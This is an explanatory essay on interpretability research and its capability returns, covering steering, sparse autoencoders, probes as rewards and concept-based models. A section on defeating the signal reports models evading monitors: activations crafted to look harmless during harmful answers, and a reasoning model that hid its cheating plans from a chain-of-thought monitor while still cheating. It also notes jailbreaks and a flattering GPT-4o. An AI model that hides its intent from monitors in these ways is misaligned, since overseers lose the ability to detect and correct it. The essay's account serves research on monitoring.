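The number α sets the strength, and a negative α makes the model calmer. Suppose activation vectors have only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for angry text and (1, 1) for calm text. Then w is (2, 0). With α = 0.5, the vector (1, 4) becomes (2, 4). The first number moves towards anger, while the second, which might represent the subject of the sentence, stays the same. In practice, the two sets of text also differ in unintended ways, and w includes those differences. Too large an α can make the model's writing incoherent, so researchers try several strengths and keep the best.

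### Drawing out true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used steering to make Meta's LLaMA 7B more truthful. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. First they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, on the output of each attention head. The best probe could tell true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own answers were about 40 percentage points less accurate than the probes, so its activations seemed to contain information that its answers didn't reflect.

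The team then picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. At every token, they moved each head's output in the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, by 15 times the standard deviation along that direction. The score below multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't score well by always answering "I have no comment". Each method could use 5% of the questions as examples.

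| Method | Truthful and informative | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 2.16 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 2.10 |
| Steering | 43.5% | 2.48 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | not reported |
| Examples in the prompt and steering | 51.4% | not reported |

Steering outperformed fine-tuning, but putting examples in the prompt outperformed both and required no access to the activations. Adding steering to the examples raised the score by only two more points. Steering also raised the model's loss on ordinary web text by 0.32. That is a large increase, even allowing for the different text, since a hundredfold increase in compute lowered loss by 0.20 in the earlier scaling example.

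The steered model still did somewhat better on three other question-answering benchmarks, including MMLU, where its score rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. The gain may therefore be broader, but the comparison had no prompting or fine-tuning baseline. Steering affected what the model wrote much more than how it ranked possible answers. On multiple-choice versions of the TruthfulQA questions, accuracy barely changed in the main comparison (25.7% to 25.9%).

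Steering helped more on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%, although the team used half of the benchmark to find the directions for each test. Because the shift is the same for every token, a developer can build it into the model permanently, which adds almost no computation when the model runs.

### Steering a base model towards reasoning

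*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per task, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models. They were also more likely to express uncertainty or switch approaches.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether training creates these habits or only teaches a model when to use habits it already has. They combined a base model with a reasoning model developed from it:

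1. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, using its activations.
2. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector for the base model. Training adjusted the vector until it pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token in places where the two disagreed.
3. The base model then wrote answers to new problems. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the program checked which kind of step the reasoning model was taking and added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

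They tried this on nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models had learned by reinforcement learning alone, four by distillation from a stronger reasoning model, and one (QwQ-32B) by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. These are some of their results on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of the gap closed |
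|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for the others. The two smallest models and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raised the 76% average considerably. For the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, steering closed only about half of the gap on the two harder benchmarks.

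The effect depended on both the trained vectors and the choice of which one to apply. When the program picked the kind of step at random, the share of the gap closed fell to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs that Venhoff's team checked. When random directions replaced the trained vectors, the steered model did worse than the unsteered base model. The program also steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning, and a handful of vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems.

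This is good evidence that steering can draw out an ability without creating it. The base model must already have been able to carry out most of the steps, or no vector could have prompted them. The result also fits Millidge's view that reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned in pre-training. On this view, compute and data create much of the ability, and reinforcement learning teaches the model when to use it.

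Some of the gap may have had little to do with reasoning. The base model with 32 billion weights scored slightly lower than the one with 7 billion on both MATH500 and GSM8K. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so it probably lost marks for some other reason, such as stopping at the wrong point. Venhoff's team thinks the figure for distilled models was low because distillation teaches new kinds of step, but acknowledges that their method may have failed to find the right vectors. The tests also covered only mathematics.

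The method doesn't save compute, because the program has to run the reasoning model alongside the base model at every token. In nearly every case, the pair also does worse than the reasoning model alone. Ordinary training can have a similar effect with very few changes. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which a minimal form of LoRA recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. Their own finding might help someone design a form of post-training that takes less compute, but they didn't test one in the experiment.

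### How a sparse autoencoder works

Venhoff's team sorted the reasoning steps without deciding in advance what the kinds would be. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first network's activations in terms of a few active features. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

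z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are learned. In a common version, σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction in the activations. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. Most sparse autoencoders have many more features than x has numbers, although Venhoff's had only 5 to 15.

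Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Suppose x is (3.1, 3.9), λ is 1, and the features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features together can rebuild x exactly, for a loss of 2. The third feature alone, with a strength of 4.98, leaves an error of about 0.02, for a loss of about 1.02. Training therefore favours the description with one active feature.

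If a feature is active mainly in text about baseball, researchers label it "baseball". They usually have a language model suggest the labels. To steer with feature f, they set its strength to a chosen value α and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The new activation vector is x + (α − z_f)d_f, where x is the original activation vector, z_f is the feature's old strength and d_f is its direction. This is ordinary steering, but finding the vector doesn't require labelled examples.

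### Comparisons with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such vectors work. It used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion weights, and 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions.

A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero. A method therefore couldn't score well by making the model just repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

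Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Of the methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1, a new method that learns its vector from labelled examples, was competitive with these. Sparse autoencoders did worse than both ReFT-r1 and the difference between two averages. They were also uncompetitive at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

The methods that needed labels had 144 examples per concept, which a language model wrote for less than a cent in total. This weakens the main advantage of sparse autoencoders, that they don't need labels. Geiger argues in his talk that anyone who can describe what a feature should do can use that description to collect examples and train a better feature. He also thinks steering still lacks a setting where it is clearly the right choice, but suggests it might replace some of the instructions in a prompt that contains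 a thousand of them.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench's results for sparse autoencoders partly reflected bad feature labels. They relabelled features by comparing them with the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They then discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and chose a separate steering strength for each remaining feature. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to AxBench's results for LoRA, though they still did worse than prompting.

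The reply shows that AxBench underestimated some features, but it relies on labelled data, which removes much of the method's appeal. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result shows that some features steer well, not that users can find a good feature for any concept they need. They consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable point about how much the features reveal, but it gives developers no reason to choose a method that works less well than prompting.

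In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a different use. They wanted to detect harmful requests hidden inside jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. They expected a probe that used only a few sparse-autoencoder features to pick up fewer accidental patterns than one that used all the activations, and so to cope better with jailbreaks that weren't in its training data.

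Ordinary linear probes performed almost perfectly, and probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse. Partly because of this result, the team stopped treating basic research on sparse autoencoders as a priority.

A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It found several tasks where sparse autoencoders seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data and accidental correlations, but simple methods then achieved similar results on each. The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to uncover habits they had trained into small models. Sparse autoencoders helped so little that the researchers left them out of the main results.

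Wu and colleagues mention one exception, a study in which sparse autoencoders offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in its code. Kantamneni's team doesn't rule out other uses. Geiger thinks sparse autoencoders might reveal a feature that nobody had thought to look for, and Venhoff's team used one in roughly this way. But for predicting or controlling a property that developers can already name, simpler methods have usually worked at least as well.

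### Using probes as rewards

Ordinary probes work well enough that they could also be used in reinforcement learning, which needs an automatic way to score a model's attempts. Scoring is easy for arithmetic but hard for a long answer full of factual claims. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes as the scorer to try to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

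They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on a collection of about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. The process had five steps:

1. While the model answers, a probe finds the words that make up each factual claim.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If this probability is high enough, the program shows the claim to the model again and asks it to keep, retract or correct it.
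4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Each estimates the probability that the model has dealt with the problem properly. The program multiplies this by two scores from the original model, for readability and for staying on topic, to get the reward.
5. Reinforcement learning strengthens the responses that earned high rewards.

The probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which could search the web to check claims. At test time, the trained model wrote 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim, and the reward probes helped choose the best one. The whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model:

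| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The model corrects or retracts a false claim | 13 |

If a developer released the trained model without the probes, only the 10% reduction in hallucinations would remain. The largest part of the total reduction comes from inserting corrections while the model is still writing. The same monitoring and corrections also reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in the original model, which had no reinforcement learning. Training therefore accounts for about half of the total reduction, and monitoring and correction for the rest.

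The monitoring probes caught 56% of the hallucinations and missed the other 44%. Of the ones they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly.

Prasad's team had the original Gemma model write up to 256 responses to each hallucination, then chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The probes outperformed the ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. The activations therefore contained information about the quality of a response that the ratings didn't capture. The comparison only tested choosing among finished responses, so it doesn't show how well Gemma's ratings would have worked as rewards during training.

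Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad's team estimates that having Gemini check the same responses with web searches would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. These figures exclude the cost of labelling the examples used to train the probes, which also required Gemini. As with distillation, the saving depends partly on a larger model that someone else had already trained. The team did not train a model on Gemini's scores to compare with the one trained on the probes' scores.

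The result is a gain in reliability. On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored about the same as the original:

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3% | 27.3% |

The model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it didn't become more truthful by saying less. Gemini rated its answers better 50.9% of the time. The improved accuracy would be useful to people who need long factual answers, but it didn't help the model solve harder problems. The full system also takes extra compute each time it is used, because it makes 32 attempts per suspicious claim.

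Still, this is one of the more plausible ways interpretability could improve capabilities. If a probe could grade a proof or a research plan for a ninetieth of the usual cost, a developer could run far more reinforcement learning on the same budget. Nobody has shown this yet. The original model would need to contain a good signal about whether such work is correct, and a reliable grader would have to label the probe's training examples.

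### Steering during fine-tuning

Persona vectors let developers use an internal signal in training without turning it into a reward. In the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues made steering vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and inventing facts by comparing a model's activations when it was told to show each trait and when it was told to avoid it. Fine-tuning on flawed data often shifted the model's activations along one of these vectors, and the corresponding trait became stronger.

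Steering the model away from the unwanted trait after fine-tuning suppressed it but could lower MMLU scores. Steering the model towards the trait during fine-tuning worked better. Suppose the flawed data would push the activations two units towards flattery. If a program already adds those two units, training doesn't need to change the weights much to produce them. When the program stops adding them after training, most of the flattery disappears.

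Steering during training limited the unwanted traits and preserved MMLU scores better than steering afterwards did. The benefit was again in reliability, since the models avoided some of the damage from bad data but did not get better at what MMLU measures. The experiments used two open models with seven and eight billion weights, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

### Building interpretability into the model

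Researchers at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, trained a model to use named concepts from the start (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). They collected more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program that used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then added a concept module just before the part of the model that scores each possible next token.

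A token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from named concepts and from an unlabelled part that holds everything else. For example, "umpire" might get a score of 5, with 3 from baseball, 1 from law and 1 from the unlabelled part. Turning off the baseball concept would reduce the score to 2. This breakdown is part of the calculation that produces the output, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives only an approximate breakdown of a finished model's activations.

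To measure how the module affects performance, Madsen's team trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. They tested both ordinary language models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens throughout a passage. The module made both kinds worse by what the team describes as a small, fixed offset. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unlabelled part.

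A "fixed" offset may not mean a constant relative compute requirement, because the team describes the offset as a shift in the "compute-optimal scaling exponents". If these exponents determine how loss falls with compute, even a constant shift means that the relative compute requirement grows with scale, as in the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers. If they determine only how to divide compute between model size and data, the requirement could stay the same. A very small difference would be hard to detect in either case. Lowering a loss exponent from 0.093 to 0.092, for example, would raise the relative compute requirement by only about 8% over a thousandfold increase in compute.

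The team's largest model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion weights, 4% of them in the concept module. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This comparison doesn't separate the module's contribution to the shortfall from the effect of training with less compute. The scaling experiments are better evidence because they changed one thing at a time.

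Training Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens took roughly 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual approximation, which doesn't include labelling the tokens. Grok 4's training run used nearly 8,000 times as much compute. The smaller experiments predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11, but a hundredfold increase in compute can lower a large model's loss by less than that.

These results weaken the common assumption that interpretable models must fall further behind other models as they grow. The models with the concept module still performed slightly worse at the same compute, so the results don't show a capability gain. A developer might accept slightly worse performance for a model that is easier to inspect and correct.

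### Can a model learn to defeat the signal?

A probe used as a reward measures only a sign of good behaviour. Training reinforces any change that raises the reward, whether it makes the model more accurate or produces activations that the probe misclassifies. In the second case, the developer has a worse model and a broken monitor whose scores show an improvement.

There is evidence that a model can satisfy a monitor without behaving as the monitor was meant to ensure. Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can search for inputs that make a model's activations look harmless to a monitor while the model still gives a harmful answer. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a reasoning model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing down its plans but kept cheating. Neither experiment used probes as rewards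 to reduce hallucinations.

Prasad's team tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the new model writes, and the probes read the copy's activations, so the new model can't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn wording that the probes wrongly score as a good correction, which is one reason the reward also includes scores for readability and staying on topic.

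The precaution seems to have worked in this case. As training continued, Gemini rated more of the model's corrections as successful, which wouldn't happen if the model were learning only to fool the probes. The reward probes also chose responses about equally well using the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training examples, so the model could have learned to exploit errors that Gemini and the probes share. Prasad's team checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

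The training run lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might change the result. Choosing the best of 32 responses with the same probes adds more optimisation pressure. A frontier developer would probably train a more capable model for longer, which would create more chances to find a weakness in the probes.

A developer can reduce the danger by keeping some probes out of the reward. In Prasad's experiment, the two probes for detecting false claims didn't score the model's responses. When they were applied to the trained model's activations, 85% of the claims they flagged were false. This suggests that they were still usable as monitors after the short training run, though they missed nearly half of the hallucinations.

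## Why the capability returns have been small so far

No published study appears to report a compute-equivalent gain for interpretability itself. The closest work may be a training method from Meta that uses concepts as well as words. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) ran a small GPT-2 model on the training text and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that most influenced its predictions. They then trained a new model to predict those features, compressed its predictions into one vector per token, and inserted that vector after the token's own activations.

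One training method inserts an extra vector for each token partway through the network. With it, a model with 1.38 billion weights matched ordinary training using 21.5% fewer tokens, but every layer after the insertion has to process two vectors per token instead of one. The method saves compute only if this adds less than about 27% to the work per token, so the vectors would have to be inserted in roughly the last quarter of the network. The main runs also used 200 billion tokens of OpenWebText, repeating that collection more than 20 times. A developer with plenty of fresh text might save less.

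There are several possible reasons for such a thin record, and they have different implications for future returns.

### How much of a network the tools recover

A network seems to represent far more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by giving features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, one of which stored five features in two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon.

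These features, labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, are each 72 degrees from their neighbours. If only A is active, at strength 1, reading the activations along A's direction gives 1. Reading along B or E gives 0.31, and reading along C or D gives −0.81, although none of those features is present. A threshold of 0.5 would remove all these false signals. But if A and C are both active at strength 1, reading along either gives only 0.19, while reading along B gives 0.62, so the threshold would remove both active features and keep B, which is inactive.

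Such errors are uncommon if the features are rare. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about one token in a thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes superposition as compression that causes this interference. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) adds that superposition reduces the compute needed for training, and that building networks without it may be impractical until developers have orders of magnitude more compute. Superposition therefore contributes to networks' efficiency while making them hard to interpret.

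Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo this compression. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold difference is about 17 months of scaling.

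A more common measure compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the same autoencoder looked almost perfect, avoiding 98.2% of the increase in loss that zeroing causes. Suppose a model of Chinchilla's size has a loss of 1.97, and zeroing the activations raises it to 7. Avoiding 98.2% of that increase leaves the loss at 2.06. This is only 0.09 too high, but by the corrected scaling formula, a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute would do as well.

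Even the 10% figure probably overstates how much researchers understood. Gao's team replaced the activations at only one layer, and replacing them at every layer would probably compound the errors. The figure also measures how well the features rebuild the activations, not whether anyone can explain the features. Many of them, especially in GPT-4, were active in text that didn't fit a single clear meaning. In GPT-2, the team replaced the features with predictions from simple word-pattern explanations. The result captured more of the model's performance than a weak baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens.

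Later improvements seem to have been gradual. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer type of autoencoder on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one that earlier work had found slightly better than the type Gao's team used. Replacing activations in layers 2 to 4 still hurt the model's performance markedly more than replacing them in the first two layers. On attention outputs, autoencoders with four times as many features gave less stable results. Progress is also hard to track because some papers, such as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), still report the more flattering score.

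Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, so the problem gets harder as models grow. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that much of the error comes from ordinary features the autoencoder hasn't learned. If so, better autoencoders could recover those features.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) doubts that any tool can give people a usable explanation of a frontier model. Its weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could describe what they do, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. Potts rejects this kind of pessimism because people designed and built neural networks, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, which biologists study anyway.

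But weak tools can't be the whole explanation. Researchers understand induction heads unusually well, yet the designs that drew on them, such as H3, brought no lasting gain at equal compute. Linear probes can read some properties almost perfectly without reconstructing the network, but the best result so far from using them in training is a model that makes fewer false claims, rather than one that solves harder problems.

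### Competing with training and trial and error

Even a perfect description of a network would be of little use if ordinary training had already made the improvements it suggested. For a small change δ to the weights, the loss changes by about

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The gradient g is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the matrix H describes how those slopes change. At a minimum, g is zero and the term containing H can't be negative, so no small edit lowers the loss. Large models usually stop training before they reach a minimum, but further training can then use the gradient to lower the loss, adjusting every weight at once. To improve on training, a person editing the weights must find a large change that training would miss or aim at something the loss doesn't measure.

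Training doesn't determine the network's design or the training settings, but developers can improve these by testing variants. Evhub's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes Olah's hope that interpretability would let developers replace this trial and error with "deliberate design". In a comment on the post, Olah called current practice and automated searches for network designs "formidable competitors". He thought design based on understanding needed a lot of progress to catch up. He also expected interpretability to pay off in other ways before it accelerated capabilities, and the record since 2019 fits that prediction.

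One advantage of competing methods is speed. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* suggests that engineers change a setting and check the result too quickly for most interpretability tools to help. As a counterexample, it notes that tools for visualising a training run often shorten this cycle. But these tools mostly plot measurements such as the loss, and few people would credit mechanistic interpretability for them.

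Trial and error is also expensive. Rohin Shah argued in the 2019 discussion that putting AI systems together at random only seems to work because nobody sees all the failures. OpenAI would have saved about $450 million if a tool had let it skip a tenth of the compute it bought in 2024 for work other than final training runs. A better method could therefore save a lot of money, but nobody has shown that interpretability can do this.

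*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a similar argument about 70 years of AI research. In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Go and computer vision followed the same pattern.

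He attributes this to researchers designing methods as if the available compute were fixed, when much more becomes available soon after a typical project ends. Knowledge built into a system helps at first, but later stops helping and can even hold the system back. He therefore recommends building in only general methods for searching and learning.

Writing chosen facts into a model's weights is close to what Sutton warns against. Studying a network to find what limits its learning is different, a distinction Potts uses in his reply. His example is how a Transformer represents each token's position. One early scheme used a separate learned vector for every position. A model with vectors for 2,048 positions has none for token 2,049, and what it learns about tokens 5 and 6 may not carry over to tokens 1,005 and 1,006. Later schemes used the distance between tokens, which is 1 for both pairs.

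According to Potts, researchers found these schemes partly by studying what Transformers had learned, and the schemes helped make today's long prompts possible. They contain no human knowledge about language, and using more compute with the old scheme would not have been enough.

The example shows that Sutton's lesson does not rule out gains from interpretability. It is weaker evidence that interpretability produced this gain, because the flaw in the old scheme is visible from its design without looking inside a trained network. If Sutton is right, the findings most likely to last are those that help a model use additional compute better.

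### Explanations that arrive late

Developers must choose a model's design and data before training it, but researchers can explain what it learned only afterwards. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about them, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

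Interpretability results can come long after a model's release. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Gao's team published its autoencoder in June 2024. At fivefold growth a year, the compute for the largest training runs would have increased about 7.5-fold in those 15 months. OpenAI's own staff probably saw the results earlier. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla involved in one task. AI Frontiers reports that these parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete even for Chinchilla.

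Researchers also have to redo much of the work for each model. In *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's researchers released autoencoders for seven models. Each autoencoder covers one layer of one model, and the team trained two per layer, 544 in all.

But some findings do carry over from one model to another. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found similar mechanisms, such as induction heads, in models of different sizes. A paper by He and colleagues cites evidence that interpretable features appear in several families of models. Tack and colleagues used features from a 2019 model with 124 million weights to help train one eleven times as large. The delay in explaining a model is therefore a serious obstacle when the findings apply only to that model, but much less of one when they concern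 mechanisms that most language models share.

### Little effort, mostly aimed at safety

The returns may be small because few people have tried to improve models through interpretability. This explanation is hard to test directly, since there seem to be no reliable public figures for the field's headcount or budget. AI Frontiers rejects it, saying that companies and research institutes have put "talent and millions of dollars" into interpretability over about 15 years. That may still be little by industry standards, since even $500 million would be less than 3% of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2025.

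The hardware used in individual projects gives another rough indication of interpretability's share of the industry's resources. He et al. trained their autoencoders on 14 chips, whereas OpenAI probably used tens of thousands to train GPT-4.5. A single published project is not equivalent to a flagship model, but the difference makes it plausible that this share is small.

Barez and colleagues write that concerns about AI safety motivate many studies of mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues list five practical goals for interpretability, and only one of them, improving how models train and run, is mainly about performance. The other four are monitoring models for dangerous behaviour, changing how they behave, predicting what they will do, and extracting knowledge from them.

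The focus on safety may not be the main reason capability returns have been small, because one might then expect large returns in safety. Potts, who is otherwise optimistic about the field, doesn't see them yet. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals to find or solve the problem.

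Some researchers, including Tack's team and the designers of H3, have also aimed directly at performance, with modest gains. Researchers had tried to make sparse autoencoders useful, but the autoencoders still lost to simple probes and prompts. More effort might still produce a breakthrough, but a lack of effort doesn't explain why the tested methods so often lose to simpler ones.

### Gains that outsiders can't see

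Interpretability may have helped more than the public record suggests. A compute-equivalent gain of g saves as much compute as this many days of scaling:

365 × ln g / ln 4.1

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 1.2-fold gain equals 365 × ln(1.2) / ln(4.1), or about 47 days of compute growth, and a twofold gain equals about 179 days. With the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, the figures fall to 41 and 157 days.

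Nobody could spot a 1.2-fold gain, which equals about 47 days of scaling, by watching new models come out, because release dates vary by more than that and companies change many other things at the same time. Mertens and colleagues also found efficiency differences far larger than 1.2-fold between models from the same company. But ten independent 1.2-fold gains would multiply to 6.2-fold, or more than 15 months of scaling, and outsiders would see only faster algorithmic progress.

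Companies have commercial reasons to keep such gains secret, and some safety researchers worry that publishing interpretability discoveries could speed up dangerous capabilities. In the discussion of *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, one reader argued for this reason that such discoveries should go unpublished by default. If researchers follow this advice, the most useful findings are the least likely to be published.

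Gains can also be hard to notice when they come from routine engineering fixes. The Qwen Team used its autoencoders to address two faults, switching languages in the middle of an answer and repeating text endlessly. To discourage language switching, the team penalised the features of the unwanted language during fine-tuning. Endless repetition is normally rare, so the team steered the model into producing examples of it, which reinforcement learning could then use to teach the model to avoid it.

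This shows that a leading developer has used interpretability to improve models. A user would notice only that the model made fewer mistakes, and would probably credit better post-training. Potts complains that sceptics similarly credit any improvement from interpretability to something else, because they define interpretability as pure analysis.

Looser accounting can also exaggerate gains. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says that interpretability makes training noticeably more efficient by letting developers fine-tune only the parts of a network that matter for a task. In one case it describes, researchers updated just 0.01% of the weights. But running the model on the training examples takes a third of the operations in full training, so updating fewer weights can't cut the compute for the same examples by more than a factor of three. Before reasoning models, fine-tuning was also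 such a small part of training that the savings would have had a tiny effect on the total.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the lack of larger gains in open research. Controlled comparisons can detect improvements that don't show up in the history of released models, and Gundlach's team measured gains as small as 1.09-fold in a tiny Transformer. Small gains are harder to detect in large models, since a 1.2-fold gain lowers the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by only about 0.005. But a twofold gain from a public method should be clear in small models, and other laboratories would have good reason to copy it. Companies may well be hiding several small gains, but the open literature gives little reason to suspect a large one.

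### What the explanations predict

These explanations are compatible with one another, but they imply different things about future returns:

| Main reason for the small returns | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The tools recover too little | Returns grow if the tools improve, but stay small if no usable description of a large network exists |
| Training and trial and error are strong competitors | Returns stay small where developers can score results cheaply, but may grow where they can't |
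| Explanations arrive too late | Returns stay small for findings about one model, but may grow for mechanisms that many models share |
| Few people have aimed at performance | Returns grow with more effort or a change of aim |
| The gains are hidden | Returns are already larger than they look and need not stay small |

The explanation that training is hard to beat has the best support, because it also accounts for the cases in which researchers understood a mechanism or could read a property well and still gained little. But training is hard to beat only at improving what developers can measure, so this explanation doesn't predict small returns everywhere. The fix for checkerboard patterns in images, the use of probes to reduce false claims and the Qwen Team's work on repetition all dealt with faults that standard benchmarks mostly miss.

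## Whether interpretability and weight editing will pay off

The case for larger returns starts with Chris Olah's views in 2019, as Evan Hubinger interprets them. Olah hoped that deliberate design would replace trial and error in AI development, which he compared to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has only seen such bridges may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one.

Olah's hope rests partly on the idea that people could translate a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would describe the whole network faithfully. He also expected stronger models to be easier to understand, up to a point, because he thought weak models lack the capacity to represent ideas cleanly and rely on muddled substitutes. He had found that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, had clearer concepts than the older AlexNet. He thought this trend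 would continue until models reached roughly human level and began to use concepts that were still clear-cut but alien to people.

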